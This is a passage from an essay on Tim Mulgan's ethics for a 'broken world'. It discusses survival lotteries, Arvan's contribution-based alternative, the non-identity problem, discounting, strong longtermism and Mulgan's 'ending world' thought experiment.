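Because people differ in how much risk they will accept, the lecture also considers a lottery that lets them choose. A Safe ticket gives a high chance of a small bundle of goods, and a Risky ticket gives a lower chance of a larger one. Ascetics take Safe tickets and ambitious gamblers take Risky ones. The result might be a society of workers and aristocrats, in which the aristocrats live better but die in greater numbers whenever the population has to shrink. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone has the combination of comfort and danger they prefer. Real societies contain more than two attitudes to risk, so the lecture proposes a procedure for designing the lottery, which is fair if you would be "relaxed" about living under it.

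In an invented example, a hundred people have 80 units of food, and one unit keeps one person alive. A Safe ticket gives an 80 per cent chance of 1 unit, and a Risky ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of 1.6 units. Both use 0.8 units on average, so the larger ration comes with a lower chance of survival.

| Tickets chosen | Safe winners | Risky winners | People alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Safe | 80 | 0 | 80 |
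| Half Safe, half Risky | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| All Risky | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When half of them choose Risky, fifteen more people die. The twenty-five Risky winners hold 40 units but need only 25 to stay alive, so the spare 15 would have saved fifteen people. All the extra deaths are among people who chose Risky, since a Safe ticket gives the same 80 per cent chance of survival whatever anyone else does. If a gambler counts death as zero and compares the average value of each ticket, she should choose Risky only if life on 1.6 units is more than 1.6 times as good as life on 1. Some people may think it is. But if she dies, her children and the neighbours who depend on her work also lose, and they didn't choose her ticket.

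Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would abolish Risky tickets. Rawls probably would too, because he has the parties in the original position avoid risk, as Arvan points out. The variant fits better with Mulgan's suggestion in the NZ Herald that a right might become an equal input to collective deliberation, followed by an equal chance to live or die. People who deliberate together could decide how many lives they are willing to lose for the sake of choice.

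### Arvan's objections

Arvan thinks people in a broken original position would reject both lotteries. For Rawls, a rational agreement is one people would willingly keep after the veil lifts, and Arvan says the losers won't. An aristocrat who chose a Risky ticket will admit he knew the odds but still refuse to die. In a run of good harvests, workers will ask why they should live only to thirty when aristocrats get enough food to reach fifty.

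Both reactions are likely. But some people die early under any arrangement in a broken world, and few of them will want to keep the agreement under which they die. If their refusal were enough to rule out a lottery, it would rule out every other arrangement too. Arvan therefore has to show that losers would accept some other scheme more readily.

Arvan also says that some people, including him, find it abhorrent to leave survival to chance. He would rather compete for food and lose. People behind the veil might turn out to be like him, so they can't assume that everyone will tolerate a lottery. But they might equally turn out to find it abhorrent to have to earn the right to live, and that objection would have as much claim to a veto as Arvan's.

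His most effective objection is that Mulgan assumes the lottery instead of deriving it. Student A admits this: "We don't ask whether to design a lottery." But the student is copying Rawls, so the objection would apply to Rawls too. According to Student A, Rawls never really defended liberal democracy but built a presumption in favour of it into the original position, and one of his disciples took for granted that only a fool wouldn't want to live in such a society.

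Nathanson explains that the students treat the acceptability of the lottery as one of their firmest moral judgements. Rawls's method allows this up to a point, since he wanted people to adjust their principles and their firmest judgements until the two fit together, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. This is a sensible way for people who already accept a lottery to work out what it should look like, but it gives no one else a reason to accept one. Arvan is right that it can't show that Rawls's theory *requires* a lottery. Mulgan may not be very attached to the students' constructions, since he argues in his 2015 article that the broken world creates severe difficulties for contractualists.

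### Food for those who contribute

Arvan's alternative gives everyone an equal right and opportunity to earn scarce resources in proportion to their contribution to human survival. A society might measure contributions by their effect on average lifespan, years of healthy working life and the number of people who survive. Someone who invented a better way of growing crops would earn a lot, the people who used it to grow them would earn less, and those who contributed least might not earn enough to live. People who like lotteries could still hold one among themselves, provided it helped survival. Arvan thinks losers would have no good reason to rebel, because no other scheme would let more of them survive and each had a chance to affect their own fate.

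Some people can't contribute, however hard they try. Arvan admits that a paraplegic who can't hunt or help in any other way wouldn't earn enough to survive, but says that his scheme still maximises her odds, because it maximises everyone's. That doesn't follow. Suppose that ten people in a hundred can't work. Under an equal lottery the community produces 80 rations, so everyone has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Under Arvan's scheme people work harder and produce 90 rations, which go to the 90 people who can work, and the other ten die. Ten more people survive overall, but the chance of survival for those who can't work falls from 80 per cent to zero.

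Arvan's scheme gives people an average survival chance of 90 per cent, against 80 per cent for the lottery, so someone behind the veil who wanted the best average chance would choose his scheme. Someone who applied maximin to people's chances, as Student A does, would choose the lottery. This is awkward for Arvan, who adopts maximin for the sake of argument. He could reply that in good years there would be food left over for people who had earned none, but officials would then be giving it out on some basis other than contribution.

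Proportional shares could also waste food. If an inventor earns three rations and needs one, the other two could have kept two people alive, just as the Risky winners' spare food could have kept others alive. The extra rations save lives on balance only if they lead her to add more than two rations to the supply.

Rawls would have objected to the competition itself. He wrote that "we do not deserve our place in the distribution of native endowments", and he doubted that people deserve even the character that makes them work hard, since it depends so much on their upbringing. If he was right, Arvan's scheme is partly another lottery, in which people are born with very unequal odds. Arvan answers that this is one of Rawls's more contentious claims, and that many philosophers regard effort as a matter of choice. He cites Susan Hurley, who distinguished thin luck, which removes responsibility,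 from thick luck, which doesn't. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane without a parachute has thin luck, because they can't avoid hitting the ground. Hurley counted talent as thick luck, because people are still responsible for what they do with it.

Arvan doesn't commit himself to Hurley's view, and it would help him only with some of the losers. A healthy person who refuses to farm may have only himself to blame, but paralysis that rules out every useful job is the kind of bad luck that removes responsibility. Arvan also set out to show what *Rawls's* theory requires, so he can't easily set aside what Rawls thought about desert.

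The political theorist Kai Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand can't justify a loss to the person who suffers it unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. An official can truthfully say this to someone who has just drawn a losing ticket, but not to someone who never had any means of contributing. Arvan believes that people would find it easier to die after a competition than after a draw. That may be true of people who like to compete, but the loser of a draw at least isn't told that her neighbours were worth more than she was.

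### What the lottery can concede

Arvan's paper belonged to a symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophy and Public Issues*, where Mulgan responded to the contributors in *Replies to Critics* (2014). The lecture already contains much of an answer to Arvan, because Student A's principle permits unequal tickets when they are to everyone's advantage. Suppose the community that produces 80 rations under an equal lottery could raise its harvest to 88 by guaranteeing food to its twenty most productive workers. The other eighty people would then draw for 68 rations, and their chance would rise from 80 to 85 per cent. This rewards contribution, as Arvan wants, while the people who can't work stay in the draw with a better chance than before. The community may produce slightly less than it would under Arvan's scheme, but nobody's chance falls to zero.

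In *Human Rights and the Broken World*, another contributor, Jesse Tomalty (2014), asked in what sense the broken world shows the ideal of human rights to be contingent. Mulgan and Arvan would change that ideal in different ways. We usually suppose that people have human rights simply because they are human. Mulgan's lottery keeps that basis but reduces what the right provides from survival to a chance of survival. Arvan's scheme preserves an equal right to compete but makes food something like a wage.

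## Duties to a broken future and the case for longtermism

The students of the broken world believe that the people of the affluent age wronged them, but it is hard to explain how. Harming someone normally means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and without the affluent age these students would never have existed.

### People who would not have existed

Mulgan's Club of Amsterdam report introduces the difficulty with one of Parfit's cases. A society must choose between two energy policies. One is completely safe but very expensive. The other is cheaper but buries nuclear waste at a site that will be safe from earthquakes for only a few hundred years and may well be unsafe after that. The society chooses the cheaper policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

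The choice seems clearly wrong, but the obvious explanation, that it harmed the people who died, may be mistaken. The two policies would have led to different jobs, migration and marriages. Suppose one of the victims dies at forty. Under the safe policy, her parents would never have met, and might not have been born themselves. She would never have existed, so if her forty years were worth living, the cheap policy didn't leave her worse off. The same is true of the other victims. This is the *non-identity problem*, the puzzle of how a choice can wrong people who would never have existed without it.

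The problem also damages the lecturer's argument against Nozick, which relied on the claim that property left some inhabitants of the broken world worse off than they would have been without it. Without property, history would have gone so differently that none of them would have been born. To save the argument, a critic of Nozick needs a proviso that doesn't depend on this comparison. Steiner and Vallentyne's might work, since it limits each person to an equal share of natural resources.

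Duties to people in the distant future are also hard to explain if justice is a bargain. Two neighbours on a river can agree to keep it clean because each can make trouble for the other. People in the distant future can't retaliate against us, and as Mulgan puts it, "they have nothing to offer us in return". A hypothetical bargain between all the generations doesn't obviously help, because who belongs to the later generations depends on what the bargainers decide. Rawls instead imagined contemporaries who care about their descendants, which protects future people only as far as that concern extends.

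Mulgan gives an impersonal answer, that we should choose the possible future in which people would be happier, whether or not the same people would exist in both. The cheap policy was wrong because it led to a future in which thousands died early, and we don't need to find anyone it made worse off. This handles the waste case well, but it doesn't quite support the students' complaint that we wronged *them*, since it implies only that we made the world worse. The answer also needs a further theory for futures with different numbers of people, where "happier" could mean a higher average or a larger total.

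Some social contract theories can do better than the bargain. Mulgan's paper *What Exactly Is Wrong with Human Extinction?*, published in *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, 2021), discusses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person can reject a principle without having anything to trade. Someone who stores nuclear waste carelessly disrespects anyone it might later injure, whoever that turns out to be. This account fits the students' anger better than the impersonal answer does. Scanlon's view also means that Mulgan's earlier remark that a social contract with future people "makes no sense" is true of Hobbes's kind of contract but not of every kind.

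Mulgan's article *Answering to future people* also starts from the need to justify ourselves to the people our actions affect. In its main scenario, present people can avoid a broken future only by giving up their own favourable conditions. They refuse, arguing that nobody could expect such a great sacrifice of them. Mulgan asks whether the inhabitants of the broken future would accept this excuse.

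People who enter a survival lottery every bad winter are unlikely to be impressed by someone who says he couldn't be expected to risk his own survival. But their harsh circumstances don't make them right about what others must do, and they might be more forgiving if they remembered how hard it is to give up their own rations. In any case, few people in rich countries could honestly use this excuse, because it covers emissions from growing food and heating homes in winter but not from a weekend flight to the beach.

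### Is our world already broken?

Mulgan is clear that humanity now has enough to meet the needs of everyone alive. But in the Club of Amsterdam report he argues that this may be the wrong way to count:

1. The well-being of future people matters as much as our own.
2. So the needs of "our world" include the needs of future people, and its resources include future resources.
3. If those resources can't meet all those needs, and we must choose between present and future needs, our world is already broken.
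4. In a broken world, people can't claim survival as a guarantee, but at most a fair chance of it.
5. So if we face that choice, the guarantees we now claim for ourselves are in question.

The first three steps follow the report closely. The fourth comes from its account of rights in a broken world, and the conclusion is the question Mulgan then asks.

Utilitarians accept the first premise by definition. Mulgan tries to make it attractive to others in *What is good for the distant future?* (2014), where he imagines that our civilisation has collapsed and that other people, perhaps unrelated to us, live where we live now. He asks which things left by the people who lived here a thousand years ago we are grateful for, and what else we wish they had left. He thinks we owe something to these future strangers, as "pure duties of common humanity". This is persuasive, but it is a much weaker claim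 than that we owe them as much as we owe each other. Someone can believe that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still feed her own child first. Rule utilitarians also leave people some freedom to put themselves first, so they can't infer directly from people's equal value that everyone is owed an equal share.

The second premise treats all generations as one community sharing one stock of goods, but goods can only be passed forward in time, and many can't be passed on at all. Suppose two successive generations each have a hundred people, and each person needs one ration. If they depend on a store of 150 rations that keeps indefinitely, the first generation leaves only fifty for the second when it eats its fill, and can leave more by eating less. If instead the first generation has a perishable harvest of a hundred rations and the second will have a harvest of fifty, the first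 can't help the second by eating less. A stable climate is more like the store, so the premise is reasonable for climate change, though not for every future shortage.

The number of future people isn't fixed either. If the first generation has only fifty children, the store of 150 rations feeds everyone. And if humanity lasts long enough, no finite store could meet all future needs, which would mean the world was broken before anyone burned coal. Mulgan's condition that we must *choose* between present and future needs helps avoid this result.

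The weakest point in the argument is whether the condition in the third premise holds. If rich people could protect the climate by giving up luxuries, everyone's needs could still be met, now and later, and our world would be unjust but not broken. The condition is more plausible for a poor country that needs cheap fuel now for hospitals and irrigation, but even there richer countries could pay for cleaner power. Mulgan doesn't show that our world is broken, but he does show something important, which is that it *could* be broken without anyone alive noticing a shortage.

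The argument also requires defining needs independently of what people want. In *What is good for the distant future?*, Mulgan points out that people who have never seen a forest might prefer computer games to forests, so he thinks we should try to leave them things that make lives go well, such as drinkable water and a stable climate. If our obligations depended only on what future people wanted, a generation could meet them by raising children who expected very little.

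### Seventy years or fifty

Mulgan's main example is about health. Suppose we insist on seventy years of good health for ourselves and on the investment in medical technology this requires. Our descendants can then hope only for a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. Mulgan asks whether we can still think of seventy years as a right, and if so, "why is it a right for us and not for future people?"

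One reply is that people have a right to whatever their own society can provide, so a rich generation can have a right to seventy years and a poor one to fifty. That works when the later generation is poor through bad luck, but it works badly here because our seventy years are the reason they can expect only fifty. We would be causing their poverty and then using it to explain why they are entitled to less.

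This doesn't determine how many years we should give up. If each year we sacrificed gave our descendants one more, both generations could have sixty. If it gave them only a month, we would have to give up many years to reach equality, and they would gain few. If it gave a year to each of the next five generations, the total gain would be five times our loss, and it would grow with each further generation that benefited. Mulgan leaves such questions to social deliberation, though the people with the most to lose can't take part in it.

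He then raises the possibility of a survival lottery across generations, asking whether we should hold one too if guaranteeing our own basic needs will force our descendants to hold one. In the NZ Herald, he says we can't keep our own guarantees unless we think we somehow "deserve the winning tickets".

Nobody could actually run this lottery, since people who don't exist yet can't draw tickets, and no draw could change who was born first. In practice, present people would have to accept a greater risk of dying so that later people had a smaller one. Suppose all hundred members of one generation will survive, while each of the next hundred will have a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If each ration saved now keeps one later person alive, saving twenty would give both generations an 80 per cent chance. The number of survivors would still be 160, so fairness would be the only reason for the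 change. If half the saved rations spoiled, twenty people would die now to save ten later, and a utilitarian would normally object.

The present generation would also have to trust the next one. If twenty people give up their lives to leave food for the future, their children could eat it themselves. Officials can enforce the results of an ordinary lottery on everyone who enters, but they can't hold people to an agreement that lasts for centuries. A lottery across generations is therefore much less useful as a policy than as a way to show that we have no special claim to safety.

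### Discounting without growth

Economists often give less weight to future losses than to present ones, a practice called discounting. Even small discount rates have enormous effects over long periods. Mulgan notes in his 2020 book that at 5 per cent a year, it isn't worth spending one dollar to prevent a catastrophe in five hundred years unless it would cost about $137 billion.

A standard formula for the discount rate, named after Frank Ramsey, is r = δ + ηg. Here δ (delta) is the rate at which we discount well-being merely because it is in the future, sometimes with an allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1.5, an extra dollar does someone about 35 per cent as much good as it would do a person who consumes half as much.

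Mulgan rejects pure time preference, as most utilitarian philosophers do, though he accepts discounting for uncertainty. He also thinks it is reasonable to discount for growth if we are confident that future people will be richer. But he points out that this argument reverses if they will be poorer, and the formula shows by how much. Suppose δ is 0.1 per cent, η is 1.5, and a policy will cause a loss of $1 million in a hundred years. With continuous discounting, we multiply the loss by e^(−100r):

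| Growth per year (g) | Discount rate (r) | Consumption in 100 years, compared with now | Weight of the loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 7.4 times | about $45,000 |
| 0% | 0.1% | the same | about $905,000 |
| −1% | −1.4% | 0.37 times | about $4.06 million |

The same loss counts ninety times as much in the declining world as in the growing one, only because we assume different rates of growth. So someone who says that future people matter equally can still end up almost ignoring their losses, just by expecting them to be rich.

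Even a small chance of decline raises the expected weight of the loss. If there is a 90 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 10 per cent chance of 1 per cent decline, the expected weight is about $446,000, ten times what it would be if growth were certain. This supports Mulgan's claim that a broken future matters even if it is only credible. The probabilities still matter, however, because a 1 per cent chance of decline would bring the figure down to about $85,000.

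The formula works worst when people are close to starvation. It assumes that each loss of consumption matters a little more than the last, but losing a fifth of a ration can kill someone who needs all of it to survive. It also usually takes growth as given, even though the policy being judged might end it. The choice of discount rate matters a great deal even among rich-world forecasts. Dieter Birnbacher, writing in Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, says the economist William Nordhaus disagreed with the Stern Review, which recommended strong action on climate change, largely because Nordhaus used a much higher one.

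### Strong longtermism

If future people count as much as people alive today, and there may be a great many of them, their interests could outweigh almost everything else. *Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The case for strong longtermism*. Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes their two versions of the view, one about the value of our actions and one about what we ought to do.

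The basic argument for longtermism is that humanity could survive for a very long time, so most people may not have been born yet. Their well-being matters as much as ours. We can reasonably expect some present actions, such as reducing the risk of extinction, to improve their prospects. So the best of these actions do more good in the far future than anything we could do for people alive today. Suppose ten trillion people will live if we avoid extinction. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the world's present population. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, add that we are morally required to act because the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

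Mulgan agrees with much of this. In his 2020 book he argues that the future should dominate our ethical thinking, and in *The future of utilitarianism*, a chapter of his earlier textbook, he says that the most important moral issues are those with the most happiness or misery at stake. Judging by these texts, he and the longtermists agree about impartiality. The differences below are mostly inferences from what each side says about other topics.

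One difference concerns how much sacrifice morality can require. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill and colleagues rely on the sacrifice being small. In Mulgan's hardest cases, present people would have to give up guaranteed healthcare, or even guaranteed survival. So someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still not know whether we must enter a lottery across generations.

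The two sides may also disagree about whether to maximise expected value. A longtermist who always did so would keep making sacrifices as long as each one did more good than harm. Mulgan relies instead on the ideal code, which is less demanding. He also thinks we should consider what we do together. In his 2020 book, he imagines someone who makes a fortune from fossil fuels and gives the profits to charity. That might do the most good as a single act, but it could be disastrous if everyone reasoned the same way.

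The contrast is smaller than it looks, though, because Greaves and MacAskill's claim about duty doesn't require people to maximise everything all the time, and a moderate code may become demanding when humanity's survival is at stake. Hooker argued that the burden of teaching everyone a rule to prevent disasters limits how much the rule can demand. Kaczmarek (2016), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, replies that this limit doesn't apply to existential risks. He doesn't think this is a serious problem for the theory, because removing persistent global harms also improves our long-term chances of survival. If he is right, a rule utilitarian can do much of what longtermists want by helping people who are alive now.

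The broken world raises the more basic question of whether survival is worth as much if later lives are bad. Mulgan asks in his 2020 book whether the expected value of an inhabited future is positive or negative. Suppose one future has five more generations of ten billion people, each with a well-being of 80, and another has a thousand generations of one billion people, each with a well-being of 5. Total well-being is 4 trillion in the first and 5 trillion in the second, so someone who only adds up well-being must prefer the long, miserable future. In a paper announced by Queen's University, Owen Clifton similarly objects that the utilitarian view can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since the dystopia might contain more total happiness.

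This is a problem for the total view more than for longtermism. Longtermists can also try to make future lives better, and MacAskill and colleagues include preventing climate change among their examples. But the problem means that saving humanity and avoiding a broken world are different aims, and a policy could serve one at the expense of the other.

Mulgan's extinction paper describes such a policy. Scientists discover that cosmic rays will kill everything on Earth in two hundred years. People can either accept this and make the remaining time as pleasant as possible, or build starships that might carry a small population to another planet. Building the ships would greatly deplete the Earth's resources, and generations of passengers would live and die on board with little freedom so that their distant descendants could flourish.

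The people left on Earth have an obvious complaint about the starships, since building them makes their lives worse, but the people who would flourish on the new planet can't complain if we never build the ships, because they will never exist. Contractualists therefore find it hard to explain why we should save humanity, even if they can explain why careless storage of nuclear waste is wrong. Rule utilitarians give extinction much more weight, but Mulgan thinks they also struggle to make sense of the choice. He assumes for the sake of argument that life after the launch is still worth living, and admits that this common assumption is controversial.

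### The ending world

Mulgan's later thought experiment, the *ending world*, removes the starships, so nobody can prevent extinction in two hundred years. Strong longtermists would have very little far future left to protect, but at about 130 million births a year, 26 billion more people would still be born before the end. If we think the present generation would have serious duties to them, those duties can't depend on trillions of people living in the distant future.

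The ending world is also difficult for rule utilitarians, who usually want to leave people free to decide whether to have children. In *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, Mulgan describes two intuitions that he thinks any acceptable moral theory must respect. The first is that people act wrongly if, for no good reason, they have a child who will only ever suffer. The second is that there is no obligation to have children or not to have them. A child born thirty years before the end could have a good childhood and then die with everyone else. Her life would contain much more than suffering, so the first intuition doesn't forbid creating her, and the second leaves the decision to her parents.

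But the results of those decisions could be terrible. If people carry on having children as usual, billions of those children will die young. If almost everyone stops early, the last people will grow old with nobody to farm or care for them. A gradual decline in births might be best, but free choices may not produce one. Mulgan raises this challenge in *From Brad to worse*. A code with the best consequences might well have to restrict people's freedom to have children, at least near humanity's end.

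The same difficulty can arise without a cosmic disaster. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, argues that very low fertility is a problem for the theory because it could eventually lead to extinction, and that excessive fertility is a problem too. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and after thirty-three generations eight billion people would have dwindled to about one. Nobody would have done anything wrong by the standards of procreative freedom. A rule utilitarian could reply that governments should make it easier to have children long before considering compulsion. That is sensible advice in our world, but it would not help parents who know that their child will die at thirty.

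*Philosophy for an ending world* (2024) returns to the method of *Ethics for a Broken World*, with imaginary lectures and debates by philosophers who live in the ending world. They discuss pessimism, the meaning of life and whether it is permissible to create new people. In a separate chapter with the same title, Mulgan says he wants only to motivate the exploration of such a world, but in the book he argues that we should start projects lasting many generations to transform the values we pass on, so that they still make sense when humanity ends. Blöser reviewed the book in *Tim Mulgan, Philosophy for an Ending World* (2025).

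That is a strange ambition, since many of our values seem to depend on the expectation that others will come after us. In the ending world, a medical researcher who starts work on a cure that will take three hundred years wastes her time, but a musician who teaches a child to play does not, because the child can enjoy playing even if she will have no one to teach. Mulgan's proposal is more plausible if it means teaching people to care more about activities like the musician's, but the last generations would still need enough doctors and farmers willing to work for a future they knew would be short.
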